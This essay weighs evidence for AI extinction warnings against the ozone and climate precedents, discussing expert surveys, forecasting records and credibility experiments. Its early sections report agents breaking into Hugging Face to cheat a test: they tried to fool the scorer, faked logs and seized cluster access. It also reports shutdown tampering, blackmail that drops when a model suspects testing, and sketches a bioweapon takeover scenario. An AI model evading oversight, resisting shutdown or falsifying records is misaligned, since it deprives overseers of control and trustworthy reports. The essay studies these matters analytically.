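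The agents were looking for information about how OpenAI would score their work. They had already found a shortcut to the answers. But in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, they predicted that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, and they set out to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

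Bengio's account fits the incident well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, though that group made up only 22 percent of the 898 tasks in the test. The agents also wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, yet more than 90 percent of those active on the board as the attack gathered pace joined in.

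OpenAI traces some of this to training. In an earlier training run, agents increasingly probed networks and searched for hidden files to get answers, and the training process rewarded them for it. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately produced a similar effect in 2025. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tests, and it later tried to sabotage code meant for safety research in 12 percent of trials. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. So there is laboratory evidence that narrow misbehaviour can spread, and some evidence that developers can prevent the spread.

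Trying to pass a test is very different from trying to rule the world. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complicated, tightly linked systems eventually produce without anyone intending them. The term fairly describes the leaked passwords and connected networks that made the attack possible, but it fits the agents less well. Unlike the parts of a power station, some of OpenAI's agents persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn from the result.

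### Resisting correction

Bengio had told the US Senate that a capable AI system might resist being turned off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether models would. It gave them simple math problems, then warned them that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with instructions that clearly put shutting down ahead of finishing the problems, and the models complied. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have been confusion about which instruction took priority, which is reassuring about these models' motives, although people often give confusing instructions.

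Anthropic's researchers tested a nastier scenario the same year. A model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had closed off most of its other options, so the result is a poor guide to what the model would do in an ordinary office. In one variant, they asked it to judge whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs when it decided the situation was real, and in under 7 percent when it decided it was being tested. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is.

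The July attack included attempts to falsify records. Of the agents whose records the investigators read, at least 20 percent had written about altering those records, and about 7 percent had faked some of the commands in them. The faked commands that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. The agents did not try to hide their written reasoning. But people investigating an attack depend on the same records, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed subtler forgeries.

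OpenAI's first attempt at correction failed, though no agent resisted it. In early July the company rebuilt the system where agents had been leaving messages, which erased them. Within days new agents had set up another board, and the agent that started it knew nothing about the earlier ones. From 13 to 19 July, agents also got into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how much the agents were communicating.

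Other corrections worked. After Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, one agent decided to wait and another told the rest that the credential no longer worked. Some agents had refused to take part from the start, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. It says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These are the company's own findings after the event, and it has an interest in finding that its usual precautions work.

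### From a break-in to extinction

Scientific American described the damage disclosed so far as limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, told the magazine that the testing was "totally normal" and that the models' growing power was what had changed. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover the important question of whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

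To kill everyone, an AI system would need a weapon and a way to keep running while people tried to turn it off. To keep running for long afterwards, it would also need power stations and chip factories that worked without people. Bengio suggests how an AI might meet each requirement. It could secretly develop a biological weapon. Armies are deterred from using such weapons by the risk of infecting their own side, but an AI would not be. Robots could eventually do the physical work. He also points out that a person might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself, so the argument does not depend on the AI acquiring that goal on its own. These scenarios show that extinction is conceivable, but nobody has observed them, and no experiment comes close to reproducing them.

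Experts disagree most about this part of the argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into conclusions and their premises. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that the two arguments contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. The differences were mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about present facts.

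LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what current systems can do and that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies, and imagines personal AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second attempt after extinction, and that permanent control would be like keeping the most complicated software ever written free of bugs for a century. LeCun's precedents are all failures that people survived, so they cannot show that the next one will be survivable. But Yampolskiy needs perfection only because he makes the disputed assumption that a single serious bug would be fatal.

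A few people have tried to calculate the probability of the whole chain. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay competition entry, Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent.

### Ozone, climate and AI side by side

| | Ozone in 1974 | Climate in 1988 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal law | Chlorine destroys ozone in a repeating cycle, at rates measured in the laboratory | Greenhouse gases absorb heat, by amounts measured in the laboratory | None. An argument that most goals give a system reasons to avoid being stopped |
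| Measured quantity | CFCs in the air near the ground | Greenhouse gases in the air, and a planet 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average | Length of tasks that models complete, and how often they misbehave in tests |
| Calculation others can repeat | Ozone loss for a given amount of CFCs | Warming for a given amount of greenhouse gas | Only arithmetic on guessed probabilities, such as that of Bates |
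| Observed early harm | None | Warming, though scientists disputed its cause | Break-ins to real computer systems, with limited damage |
| Result that would refute the claim | A large unknown process that removes CFCs before they reach the stratosphere | Decades without warming while the gases increased | Clear for some steps, such as a long halt in progress. None agreed for the whole |

When Rowland and Molina warned about the ozone layer, they had a chemical law but no observed harm to point to, whereas AI researchers can point to misbehaviour but have no such law. The law was worth more as evidence because a chlorine atom reacts with ozone in the same way in a flask and at 30 kilometres, so the chemists could extrapolate from one to the other. Nobody has a rule for extrapolating from 700 agents trying to get a better mark to a machine that overpowers humanity.

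Rowland and Molina had a scientific law to work from, but they still missed the reactions on cloud particles that caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers without such a law should expect larger surprises, some of which may be pleasant.

Other scientists could also check the chemists' work, and several groups soon did. What happened at OpenAI is much harder to check. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that a thorough investigation requires outsiders to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, and ideally to remove parts of the training data to see what changes. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model. They had six days, OpenAI could remove anything confidential from their report, and there was so much material that they relied on AI agents to read it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators admit that they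 might not have noticed if it had misled them. They were not paid, and they believe that they disclosed anything important OpenAI removed, so their account is the best available, though it gives other scientists much less to work with than Rowland's critics had.

### Can anyone prove it wrong?

Sceptics such as Vermeer and Khlaaf complain that the extinction argument cannot be tested. A related objection is that the argument is really philosophy, because its terms are informal and, unlike climate science, it has no model of how events would unfold.

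Parts of the case for the AI warnings can be tested. Palisade's experiment could have found no tampering, and DeepMind's researchers did find none when they changed the instructions. Progress in AI could also stall for ten years, which would count against the warnings. Coxon's colleagues gave a date, so they will have been wrong if everybody is still here in 2031. A claim that AI will *eventually* destroy humanity has no date by which it can be proved wrong, and the more careful witnesses tend to make claims that are harder to test.

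Researchers can also shield a warning from refutation in a subtler way, by treating a model's bad behaviour in a test as evidence of danger and explaining good behaviour as the model recognising the test and hiding its intentions. That explanation may be true, and the blackmail experiment gives some reason to suspect it, but a researcher who discounts good results on these grounds has to discount bad ones too. Suppose dangerous models misbehave in 60 percent of tests and safe ones in 20 percent. Bad behaviour then triples the odds that a model is dangerous, and good behaviour halves them. If dangerous models hide so well that they misbehave in only 30 percent of tests, good behaviour lowers the odds by just an eighth, but bad behaviour raises them by only half.

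Bengio concedes that nobody has quantitative models of AI's future like the ones that produce climate projections. But he argues, as he did to LeCun, that too much is at stake to assume that AI is safe, and he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He thinks many of the reassurances he has heard are intuitions with no convincing reasoning behind them.

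High stakes make a danger worth guarding against even at a lower probability, but they aren't evidence that the prediction is true. Hansen's claim that the greenhouse effect had arrived would have been just as true or false if warming had been harmless.

Bengio also has to explain why his rule does not justify precautions against every imaginable catastrophe. He addresses the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward or punishment makes it prudent to believe in God however unlikely God's existence may be. He answers that the losses need not be infinite and that the probability is not tiny. He supports the claim about probability with a survey of AI researchers, so his answer depends partly on their judgement.

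A policy that removes a fraction *r* of a risk that has probability *p* and would kill *N* people saves *p* × *r* × *N* lives on average. If the probability is one in a thousand, the policy removes a tenth of the risk, and eight billion people would die, that is 800,000 lives, which would justify a great deal of expense. But *r* is negative if the policy increases the risk, as a ban in careful countries might if it let careless ones take the lead. The larger *N* is, the more deaths such a ban would add on average. High stakes therefore make it more important to know whether a policy helps, but they aren't evidence that it does.

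### What the probabilities are worth

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does, but there are none for extinction by AI. The suggested substitutes (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution) are not evidence of whether people can build superintelligent machines or control them. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. No known relationship connects the frequency of minor AI accidents with that of fatal ones, so incidents like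 the one at Hugging Face cannot be used in the same way.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and note that they differ by factors of a hundred or more, even among people who have spent months trying to persuade one another. This is partly because the argument multiplies the probabilities of four steps. A person who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total of 41 percent, while one who gives each step 20 percent gets 0.16 percent. A fourfold difference at each step becomes a 256-fold difference in the result.

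Bates argues that averages mislead when the estimates for each step are very uncertain, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. For example, suppose each of the four steps is either 10 percent likely or 90 percent likely, and we have no idea which. The average risk is about 6 percent, but it is below 1 percent in 11 of the 16 possible combinations and 66 percent in one. Someone who has to decide today should still use the 6 percent, but finding out which combination is the real one seems very valuable.

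Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to doubt that a forecaster's past record can show whose judgement to trust. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to expose the flaw with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another. Both numbers fall a long way if the two forecast the same events, to very roughly 100,000 under the first rule, but nobody has a record that long either.

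The example applies better to small probabilities than to large ones. If 50 independent disasters each had a 10 percent chance of happening, there would be only about one chance in 200 that none of them happened. Observers who saw none would therefore suspect that the 10 percent estimates were too high. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent can't be tested this way because there aren't 50 comparable disasters to check, which is again the problem of finding similar cases.

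Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends the numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that everyone has expectations about the future and that a figure is clearer than a phrase such as "very unlikely". Forecasts can also improve as evidence arrives. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus users raised their estimate of the chance of an invasion from 34 percent in mid-December to 70 percent by 11 February, while some newspapers and magazines were still saying that Russia would not invade.

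She illustrates the argument with two people who would revise their estimates after a huge AI-assisted cyberattack. One starts with an extinction risk of one in a million, gives such an attack a 1 percent chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1 percent chance of reaching one in a thousand already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. The slip supports her point, since nobody could have caught it if she had written "negligible" and "small".

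Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about policy. A government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and "a respected scientist feels that it is about 10 percent" is a weak explanation. But their criticism does not support a low estimate of the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay when the newsletter was called AI Snake Oil, reasonably asked how they could say that restrictions were likely to increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk reliably.

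### Forecasts that missed

In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. When a Canadian senator and physician brought this up in 2026, Hinton conceded that it "didn't come to pass". He explained that radiologists now use AI but also interpret many more images. The number of radiologists a country needs depends on both the number of scans and how many each radiologist can read, and Hinton had considered only how many each could read. He then predicted mass unemployment in call centres, where he expects no such growth in demand.

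He has also underestimated AI progress. He told the senators that ten years ago nobody, himself included, would have predicted today's language models. Bengio writes that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, including himself, thought such abilities were decades away.

Professional forecasters have done no better. In 2021 a group of them predicted that the best AI model would score about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it scored 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records in other fields gave AI a 2 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9 percent. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. These well-known misses are not a fair sample, but they suggest that Ball was right to call AI researchers' predictions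 unreliable and that the errors are often underestimates of AI progress.

Hickman thinks these records should affect whom we trust. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we should listen less when they call it all hype, and if a group of forecasters keeps getting progress right, it probably understands what drives progress. That is sensible for forecasts of capability, but to predict catastrophe, a forecaster also has to know what goals the systems will acquire, whether people will notice in time and what governments will do about it. Hinton's radiology forecast went wrong because of a much easier question of the same kind, that of how patients and hospitals would respond to a better machine.

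In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, scored the participants on the questions that had been settled by then. It found no clear relationship between how accurate people were and how likely they thought extinction was.

Climate scientists could test their forecasts more easily because they were forecasting the quantity people feared. They got a new temperature reading every year, and a modeller whose forecasts were too warm could find out within a decade or two. AI forecasters get plenty of practice at predicting scores on mathematical problems, but forecasts of how often agents will exceed their authority, and how many days will pass before anyone notices, would be closer to the danger. People could check those forecasts within a year.

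## Surveys of experts, and how far colleagues agree

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction, so people often judge the AI warnings by how many other researchers agree with them. Climate campaigners similarly appeal to agreement when they say that 97 percent of climate scientists think people are warming the planet. But the percentages in climate surveys and AI surveys usually measure different things, and the AI figures are easy to misread.

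### What AI researchers answered

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15 percent. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the full range was 0 to 100 percent.

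Another 661 researchers estimated the chance of the same outcome arising from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10 percent. This is odd, because loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A third group considered only the next 100 years and gave a median of 5 percent.

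AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that such similar answers to differently worded questions make the finding robust. The similarity does show that the finding doesn't depend on one badly written question. But Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but the difference between 5 percent and, say, 3 percent doesn't mean much.

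The next round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, received 2,052 replies (10 percent), dropped people it had invited by mistake, and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 percent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

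The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49 researchers in 100 say 10 percent or more and the rest say 5 percent or less, the median is 5. If two of the rest raise their answers to 10, the median becomes 10. The mean, which reflects every answer, rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

Low response rates would distort the results if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this in 2023 by describing the survey vaguely and offering $50. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would still make up about 34 percent of the field, rather than 51 percent.

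### Concern without a prediction

A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent expects it not to happen, but that chance can still justify precautions. An official told that a dam had a 5 percent chance of bursting would evacuate the valley, even while expecting the dam to hold. In a 2023 survey, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5 percent chance to something as bad as extinction.

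They also agreed less as the questions moved from capable AI to catastrophe. When Grace and colleagues asked about the most advanced systems of 2043, 82 percent of respondents thought it likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. The median respondent gave less than even odds to only one of the 11 traits listed, taking action to gain power.

Concern about AI has not led researchers to agree on policy. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety, but 34 percent said that faster progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34 percent chose slower progress. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can, without contradiction, put that risk at 10 percent and worry more about deepfakes, which already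 exist.

Advocates have sometimes quoted the surveys carelessly. In a 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. The question had also covered permanent disempowerment, and only 162 people had answered it. Other surveys use a much weaker definition of disaster. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count, a threshold Hurricane Katrina met.

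### What Hansen's first listeners could have learned

No survey like these existed when Hansen testified to the Senate in 1988. In 1991 Gallup telephoned 400 members of the two main American societies for meteorology and geophysics. About two-thirds thought that human-induced warming was under way, but only 41 percent thought the evidence substantiated it. This was close to what one participant at the 1989 Amherst workshop had imagined a secret ballot would show. Many scientists agreed with Hansen that the warming had begun but did not think anyone had shown it yet. When a 2007 survey repeated the questions, the figures had risen to 84 and 74 percent.

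In 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey that asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Overall, 82 percent said yes, including 75 of the 77 climate specialists who answered (97 percent). Krista Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey about ten years later.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Question | Result |
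|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1991 | 400 | Not comparable (telephone poll) | Is human-induced warming occurring? | About 67 percent yes |
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | 3,146 | 31 percent | Is human activity a significant factor? | 82 percent yes, 97 percent of specialists |
| Myers and colleagues, 2021 | 2,780 | 25 percent | The same | 91 percent yes, 99 percent of specialists |
| Grace and colleagues, 2024 (survey in 2023) | 2,778 | 15 percent | How probable is extinction or similar disempowerment from AI? | Median 5 or 10 percent, depending on wording |
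| AI Impacts, 2026 (survey in 2024) | 2,052 | 10 percent | The same | Median 10 percent |

The climate percentages are shares of people who agree that something is happening and on its cause, while the AI percentages are probabilities of a future event. One could compare them by counting the AI researchers who think the disaster is more likely than not. In 2024 these were at most 26 percent of respondents, since that was the share who gave it a probability of at least 25 percent. Asked for a yes or no, at least 74 percent would presumably have said no.

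Climate experts have also been surveyed about future catastrophes. In the winter of 1991–92 Greenpeace asked 400 climate scientists whether carrying on as usual might set off a runaway greenhouse effect. Of the 113 who replied, 13 percent thought it probable, 32 percent possible and 47 percent probably not. In 1994 the economist William Nordhaus published a survey of 19 experts, whose estimates included the chance that warming would cost the world a quarter of its income. Natural scientists gave far higher figures than most economists. Climate experts were as divided about catastrophe as AI researchers are now. Some were probably also wrong, since later research found a runaway like that on Venus practically impossible, though the respondents may have had something milder in mind. Climate science's good record on detecting warming does not extend to these answers.

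### What a committee can add

For ozone, the nearest thing to a survey of experts is the series of reports by the National Academy of Sciences. The 1976 panel endorsed Rowland and Molina's mechanism but was openly unsure how much ozone would eventually be lost, estimating anywhere between 2 and 20 percent.

A committee hides some disagreement because its members negotiate a text that all of them can accept. But they have to answer one another's objections first, whereas a survey respondent may never have defended their number to anyone. AI now has a rough equivalent in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its first full edition, published in January 2025 with about 100 contributors, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio's group,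 which was much larger than the Academy's panel, could not agree on whether the danger was plausible, while the panel was able to endorse a mechanism two years after the first warning.

### Who is an expert on extinction?

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, but people can do AI research without knowing what AI will do to the world. In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter doubted that everyone in such a broad group could be an expert, and another replied that the survey had never described them as experts on risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI experts necessarily have no track record of predicting human-level AI.

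Staff at the leading companies see the newest systems, but they publish less than they used to, so AI Impacts probably reached too few of them. Their views may well differ from those of academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former company staff, one of whom likened humanity's chances to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that it admits the sample is not representative.

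Professional forecasters are another group whose judgment could be consulted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.4 percent, while AI specialists put it at 3 percent, so the estimate differs roughly eightfold depending on which group is used.

People who study AI safety might be the obvious choice of witness, and they are the most worried. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. He asked how far people agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain ideas, rather than relying on a median probability. One statement was that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry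 3.6. Even so, 77 percent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The respondents least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the general form of Bengio's argument that an AI may resist being turned off. Field interprets this to mean that many researchers are unworried partly because they do not know the arguments. That is plausible, and Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

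But the cause could run the other way, with people who already worry about AI being more likely to read about safety. If so, the link between reading and worry is poor evidence that the worry is justified. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using Field's survey, because it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme he belonged to. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer of about 50 percent before it began, on a question adapted from one to which AI researchers had answered 5 percent.

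A better test is to expose sceptics to the arguments and see whether they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did roughly this in 2023, when 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent weeks reading and debating. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Unfamiliarity with the arguments clearly did not explain these sceptics' low estimates. Most of them were professional forecasters, though, and an AI researcher who has never encountered the arguments might respond differently.

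In climate surveys, too, specialists agree more than other Earth scientists do, and most people reasonably take that as a sign of knowledge. There is still some reason to suspect selection in AI but not in climate science. People became oceanographers and meteorologists long before anyone argued about global warming, and measurements could prove them wrong. Many people enter AI safety because they already fear a catastrophe, and so far no measurement can show that their fear is excessive.

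### Three laureates

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won their Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same body of work on neural networks. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio has called the present course Russian roulette. But LeCun thinks the risk is effectively zero, as Field notes.

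Bengio and LeCun disagree mostly about where dangerous goals would come from. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine will not have that drive unless somebody builds it in. Bengio's argument about being turned off does not depend on such a drive. LeCun replies that designers can add restrictions whenever they discover bad behaviour. Both men can find some support in the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them and people stopped them, but neither fact shows what would happen with a much more capable system.

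Two of the three laureates are worried, but this is weak evidence that most AI researchers are. If about half of AI researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, as in the 2024 survey, then three picked at random would split two to one, in one direction or the other, three times out of four. Hinton and Bengio have also influenced each other, so their views are not fully independent.

Climate science also had eminent dissenters. Ivar Giaever, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, resigned from the American Physical Society in 2011 because it had called the evidence for global warming incontrovertible. A legislator could discount his opinion fairly safely, because he was not a climate scientist and nearly all climate scientists disagreed with him. Nobody can dismiss LeCun on those grounds, because he has the same qualifications as Hinton and Bengio, and there is no group of specialists in AI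 extinction whose authority all three accept.

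## Experiments on how audiences judge scientists who warn

Counting experts doesn't settle whether Hinton or LeCun is right, so most people judge the witness instead. Experiments on how they do this measure whom people believe, not whom they *should* believe. A fraudster may score higher on a trust questionnaire than a scientist whose warning is correct.

The experiments can still test claims about audiences. Kevin Fay, the CFC lobbyist, made such a claim when he said that Rowland's outspokenness had affected how people saw him. People who compare Hinton to Rowland also make one if they expect the comparison to persuade others.

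### What advocacy costs a scientist

In summer 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked 1,235 American adults what they thought of a fictional scientist called Dave Wilson. Some participants learned that he was a climate scientist and others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station, according to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*. Each then read a Facebook post in which Wilson promoted an interview he had given.

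The post had six versions, ranging from a plain finding to outright advocacy. In one, Wilson said that carbon dioxide in the air had reached 400 parts per million. In others he weighed several policies, called for action without naming a policy, or argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power plants or for building nuclear ones. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson's credibility suffered only when he recommended nuclear power. Even then it fell only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

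Kotcher and colleagues suggest that some participants wrongly believed nuclear power was a major cause of climate change. Those participants would have thought Wilson ignorant rather than biased, so the nuclear result may not be about advocacy. The other results rule out a large loss of credibility but not a small one, because with about 200 people reading each version, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation would usually have gone undetected.

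In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) presented Wilson's views as a newspaper column and added three more topics. They showed 2,453 American adults a passage in which he described a danger, either with no proposal, with a mild one or with a tougher one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law to put up hand-washing signs, and the tougher one was a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot. Participants rated his credibility from 1 to 8.

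| Subject | How controversial readers found the tougher proposal (out of 5) | Effect of the tougher proposal on credibility | Effect of the mild proposal on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 3.64 | −0.38 | +0.22 |
| Climate change | 3.51 | +0.01 | +0.29 |
| Marijuana | 3.25 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Severe weather | 3.20 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

The effects are differences from the version with no proposal, and chance could easily explain any between −0.05 and +0.22. Only the proposal for compulsory flu shots clearly lowered Wilson's credibility, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Across the four subjects, the more controversial the tougher proposal was, the worse it was for his credibility. That order would occur by chance one time in 24, so this is only a hint, but it fits the nuclear result. Scientists seem to lose credibility for recommending things that people dislike, rather than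 for making recommendations at all.

If so, Hinton risks little of his credibility when he asks governments to make companies test chatbots before release. Coxon risks more by suggesting a temporary ban on improving AI models, though how much depends on what his listeners think of it.

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) examined protest, a more confrontational form of advocacy than a newspaper column. In October 2024, 2,856 Americans read a news article about a protest against offshore drilling, which was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist named Alex Fraser endorsed the protest, and in others he joined it. The results were 38 times more probable if his involvement had no effect on trust in environmental scientists generally than if it had one. For whether joining rather than only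 endorsing affected trust in Fraser himself, the corresponding ratio was less than two, which is weak evidence either way. Many participants may not have noticed him, since only 29 percent of those who read about Fraser mentioned a scientist's involvement when they summarised the article.

A Dutch experiment even found that advocacy slightly raised a scientist's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), 996 adults read a professor's text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers rated his credibility 5.3 out of 7 when he told them to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own, and 5.1 when he gave only the facts. His rating rose mainly because he seemed more sensitive, and readers did not find him more expert or trustworthy. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, but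 even on this topic there were signs that readers unconcerned about climate change liked the advocate less.

Fay was partly right about audiences. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and others, which found that advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. The study also found that 74 percent of Americans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific policies.

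Trust also depends on what audiences expect scientists to do. In a 2012 experiment, Anna Rabinovich and colleagues led some participants to think that climate scientists aim to inform the public, and others that they aim to persuade it. A persuasive message lowered trust in the first group and raised it in the second. Bengio may lose trust this way, because he campaigns for a treaty while chairing an international report that is supposed to summarise the evidence.

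None of these experiments measures what happened to Rowland, who lost seminar invitations and students. The 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* worried about their credibility with the public and with their colleagues, and a survey of the public can address only the first worry.

### Credibility without persuasion

A witness can keep the audience's trust without persuading it. Dablander and colleagues found that Fraser's involvement did not reduce support for offshore drilling or increase donations to environmental groups, and the Dutch professor's readers felt no more inclined to remove their tiles.

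An earlier experiment by R. S. Friedman, published in 2024, had a different result. Participants who read that an environmental scientist had engaged in civil disobedience thought the danger he described was a greater risk to humanity than those who read that he had simply urged people to act. Friedman's participants were undergraduates, and Dablander and colleagues, whose sample was much larger and more varied, generally found smaller effects. But Dablander and colleagues asked about drilling policy rather than risk, and opinions on policy are probably harder to change. Friedman's question is more relevant to AI witnesses, whose first task is to convince people that the danger exists.

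### Taking sides in politics

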